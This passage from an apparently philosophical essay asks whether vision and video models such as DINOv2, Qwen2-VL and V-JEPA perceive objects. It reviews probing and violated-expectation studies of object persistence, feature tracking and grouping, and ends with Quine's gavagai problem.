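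The misrepresentation criterion matters because an error must be attributed to either the model or the probe. Suppose a probe classifies two patches on different twins as belonging to one person. The model may have merged the twins, or the probe may have misread a model that kept them apart. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that the philosopher Fred Dretske used "information" in a sense that rules out error, so smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. A signal that wrongly joins the twins therefore can't carry the information that they are one person, and a theory that allows for mistakes needs a looser link between information and representation.

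Philosophers disagree about whether the third criterion is necessary. Harding includes it because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. *Representation in large language models* (2025) replies that neither explains anything on its own, so misrepresentation doesn't need to be part of the test. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also finds the criterion redundant for its purposes, which concern belief.

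If altering a signal causes a predictable mistake, that is excellent evidence that the model uses the signal, whether or not such mistakes belong in a definition. When Assouel and colleagues swapped the position labels of two objects in Qwen2-VL, the model gave the colour of the wrong object. A comparable experiment would alter the same-object signal so that it marked two neighbouring people as one object, while leaving their appearance and positions in the embeddings unchanged. If the model then returned one mask for both people or counted them as one, the third premise would have strong support.

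### Violated expectations in video models

Testing whether a model treats an object as persisting over time requires video, and the usual test comes from research on infants. Infants are shown a possible event and an impossible one that is otherwise the same, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. They tend to look longer at the impossible one. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) adapts this test for V-JEPA, a model that learns by predicting hidden parts of videos.

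V-JEPA has an encoder, which turns video into embeddings, and a predictor, which estimates the embeddings of the hidden parts from the visible ones. For the test, Garrido and colleagues gave the model the first frames of a video and measured

surprise = |predicted embeddings of the next frames − actual embeddings of those frames|

The model passes if its surprise is higher for the impossible video of a pair, so guessing gives 50%. The best V-JEPA models averaged 98% on a benchmark called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. Garrido and colleagues also compared five trained networks with 20 untrained ones on separate kinds of violation:

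| Violation | Benchmark | V-JEPA (%) | Untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An object ceases to exist or appears from nowhere | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| | InfLevel | 72.1 | 52.5 |
| An object's path is not continuous | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| An object changes shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |

The comparison with untrained networks shows that the architecture and the test videos can't explain these results without learning. A model trained on only 128 hours of video still scored over 70% on each property considered. But V-JEPA did not clearly beat untrained networks on GRASP videos in which objects changed colour, passed through each other or collided, or on InfLevel's tests of gravity and solidity.

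Garrido and colleagues conclude that a system can acquire an understanding of intuitive physics without built-in knowledge of objects. The results are good evidence that learning can produce sensitivity to these violations, but "understanding" is a stronger claim. Across all the methods, the researchers chose the number of context frames that gave the best score for each model and property, so the scores describe performance under favourable settings. The surprise measure covers the whole prediction, so it doesn't show whether the model kept any record of the hidden ball.

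Other kinds of model scored only slightly above untrained networks. They included VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, and two models that answer in text, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The two text models are now old, and they were tested by asking them which of two videos was impossible, not by measuring their prediction error.

### What a predictor keeps of a hidden object

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, looked for the hidden object directly in V-JEPA 2, the successor to V-JEPA. They made pairs of simple artificial videos in which a ball moved across a patterned background. Partway through, the ball vanished in one video and kept moving in the other. They hid the ball's path from the model from that moment on, then tested whether the model's predicted embeddings for the hidden region were closer to those of the video with the ball or the one without it.

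The test used 60 scenes at each point in time. With the ViT-H version of the model, the prediction for a moving ball was closer to "ball present" in 92% of scenes at first and in none 0.27 seconds later. Two other sizes of the model also lost the moving ball within about 0.3 seconds. ViT-H kept a stationary ball in 41% of scenes on average, whereas copying the last view would have kept it in 97% to 98%.

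A yes-or-no decision can conceal a weak trace, so Xie and Alanwar also measured how far the prediction lay along the line from "absent" to "present":

α = (*z* − *a*) · (*p* − *a*) ÷ |*p* − *a*|²

Here *z* is the prediction, *a* is the embedding without the ball and *p* is the embedding with it. If *a* is (0, 0), *p* is (2, 0) and *z* is (0.8, 3), then α is 1.6 ÷ 4 = 0.4. The prediction is closer to "absent", but it has moved towards "present". The large second entry of *z* doesn't affect α because adding the ball doesn't change that entry. About half a second after the moving ball disappeared, α was 0.43, compared with 0.14 when there had never been a ball and 0.87 for a copy of the last view. The predictor had therefore kept some information about the ball, but not enough to change the decision.

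Some of the failure came from how the researchers set up the test. The first test left most of each frame visible, whereas V-JEPA 2's training hides about 90% of it. When Xie and Alanwar hid that much, ViT-H kept the moving ball in at least 87% of scenes for 1.1 seconds, although the other two model sizes still lost it. The researchers hypothesize that when the surroundings are visible, the predictor fills the gap from neighbouring patches at the same moment and makes little use of earlier frames.

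The sharpest contrast between information and use came from scenes with a ball inside a closed box. For 3.5 seconds after the box closed, a probe on the encoder detected whether the ball was inside with 91% to 100% accuracy. The same probe detected the ball in the predictor's output in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that. Yet a new probe, trained on the predictor's output, almost always distinguished these scenes from ones with an empty box. The output contained the information, but not in the form the encoder uses for a ball that is present. A researcher who tested only the encoder, or used only the new probe, might have credited the predictor with remembering the ball.

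Further training changed what the predictor kept. After 3,000 steps on artificial scenes with boxes, it placed the ball in the box in every test scene drawn by the same software, and in 85% to 97% of scenes with backgrounds from natural video. Its IntPhys score rose from 84.2% to 93.3%, which might seem to confirm that it had learned permanence. But training without those box scenes raised the score as well:

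| Further training of ViT-H | IntPhys score (%) | Moving ball kept after 1.07 seconds (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moving objects | 94.3 | 88 |
| Objects that never move | 93.8 | 18 |
| Objects that jump at random in every frame | 88.7 | 58 |

None of these three models reliably kept a ball in a closed box. The first two had almost the same benchmark score but performed very differently when a moving ball was hidden, so the benchmark is a poor guide to persistence in these models. The ranking on IntPhys also changed with the scoring rule, and Xie and Alanwar couldn't reproduce published scores under one of the rules.

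Models other than V-JEPA 2 also fail. Cosmos-Predict1, which generates video one token at a time, favoured the presence of a ball in a stationary box in 87% of 30 scenes after 2.13 seconds. When the box had moved, this fell to 23%. *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (2026) shows similar errors in newer video generators. In one example, three balls passed behind a screen and Gemini Omni Flash produced a fourth. In another, Seedance 2.5 made three hidden objects appear from an empty area when the screen moved away. These examples don't show how often such errors occur, and a generator might hold information about objects that it fails to draw.

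Xie and Alanwar's evidence comes almost entirely from simple rendered scenes. Their main test with real footage placed an artificial coin on filmed hands, and the encoder itself mostly lost the coin when the hand closed. They did not run the test on videos of real objects disappearing from view. Persistence in these models is therefore partial and depends on the training and the query, which is less than the fourth premise requires.

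The persistence premise requires that a system be able to follow an object over time, not that it do so whenever it sees one. One could object that people see a deer in a photograph shown for a fifth of a second without following it. But they could follow the deer if it moved, and a still-image model could not. Someone who finds the premise too demanding can drop it, but what remains is closer to Peters and Kriegeskorte's tethered grouping than to an object file.

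### Features and re-identification

The fifth premise requires a record of what the object behind the screen is like, not only that something is there. If a brown deer goes behind a tree and a white one comes out, a system that recorded colour would register the change. V-JEPA's results are mixed, since it was sensitive to changes of shape but not clearly to changes of colour.

Human object perception is also imperfect. People can track about three or four moving objects through full occlusions, or up to eight if the objects move slowly. When the objects suddenly disappear, people can report their positions and directions but often not their colours or shapes. If something goes behind a screen and emerges with a different colour, they may still see it as one object that has changed. According to Peters and Kriegeskorte, the visual system keeps only a small subset of an object's features across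 such interruptions. It would therefore be unfair to require a model to retain everything.

Position causes a more serious difficulty. Qwen2-VL uses position to find an object's features in a still picture, but labeling a place is not enough to label an object, which can move. When Xie and Alanwar trained V-JEPA 2's predictor on natural video with masks that began partway through a clip, it learned to keep a hidden ball for longer. Yet it mostly kept the ball where it was last seen. At 0.8 seconds, its predictions matched a ball that had stopped there in 77% of scenes, and one that had kept moving in only 18%.

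People also use location to keep objects apart. The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed that the visual system follows objects with a few pointers that store no features, but these pointers move with their objects. The experiment with letters could test whether a video model's labels do the same. A researcher would briefly show different letters on two identical boxes, swap the boxes, and check which box the model linked to each letter. The model would have something much closer to object files if it linked each letter to the box that had shown it, and labels for places if it linked each letter to the box now in the old position.

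### Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts

Even if a model passed all these tests on rabbits, its unit might not be the rabbit. In *Word and Object* (1960), the philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", because whenever a rabbit is in view, so are parts of it. Pointing doesn't settle which meaning is right, since anyone who points to a rabbit also points to its parts.

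The first of two problems with same-object judgments is that any finite set of them fits many rules. If a model joins the ears, head and back of every rabbit in a test set, it might be picking out rabbits, connected furry regions or things that move together. These rules give different answers for some pictures, such as one of two rabbits huddled together, so further experiments can eliminate some of them. Other rules will always fit the results, but many will be too contrived to take seriously.

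Testing every possible pair of patches does not solve Quine's problem. If a model's output groups an ear patch with a back patch, this could mean that the patches lie on the same rabbit, or that they lie on parts that belong together in the way rabbit parts do. The answer for every pair is the same under both readings. Asking the model to count does not settle the question either, even though a picture with one rabbit contains many parts, because an output of "1" could still mean that all the visible parts belong together in one such way.

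Gareth Evans suggested in 1975 that the way speakers combine words can help show whether a word applies to whole objects or their parts. For a brown rabbit with a white foot, speakers should accept "white gavagai" if "gavagai" applies to rabbit parts, and reject it if "gavagai" applies to whole rabbits. The equivalent test for a model would be whether it attaches features such as "white", "large" and "moving left" to the whole animal. A follower of Quine can reinterpret those features too, for instance by taking "white" to mean "part of a white rabbit".

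No finite set of same-object judgments is therefore enough to determine which unit a model treats as an object. Tests of features, counting and movement narrow the choice, and interventions can show which unit explains the model's behavior. Any remaining indeterminacy also applies to claims about what other people perceive, so it isn't a special reason to deny that models perceive objects. The first problem deserves more attention in practice, because researchers have so far tested only a few of the plausible rules.

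### The step from capacities to perception

The last step can fail even if each premise is true of some model. The evidence about same-object signals comes mostly from DINOv2, that about position labels from Qwen2-VL, and that about persistence from V-JEPA. The argument requires one model in which the same unit groups patches, affects behaviour, survives occlusion and carries features. A model could instead have a grouping signal in one layer and a separate memory for motion that never uses it.

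Even a single model with all these capacities might lack something essential. Spelke and von Hofsten (1986) granted that infants organise the world into bounded, unitary, manipulable things, but still asked whether infants perceive them as objects. Young infants don't seem to understand, for example, that an unsupported object will fall. If perceiving objects required everything adults know about them, neither these infants nor V-JEPA would qualify. It seems better to treat gravity as something a perceiver may learn about objects after it can already perceive them.

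The requirement that a model anticipate the results of actions is harder to set aside. Peters and Kriegeskorte endorse a working definition on which an object is whatever comes along when someone grabs part of it and pulls, so perceiving an object partly means anticipating what an action would do. Garrido and colleagues acknowledge that V-JEPA makes predictions only as an observer, and suggest that a system may have to interact with objects to learn how they affect one another. SpelkeNet learned from video alone but can predict the result of a hypothetical push, so a model may not need a body to meet this requirement. But it would have to apply the prediction to the same unit that it tracks behind the tree.
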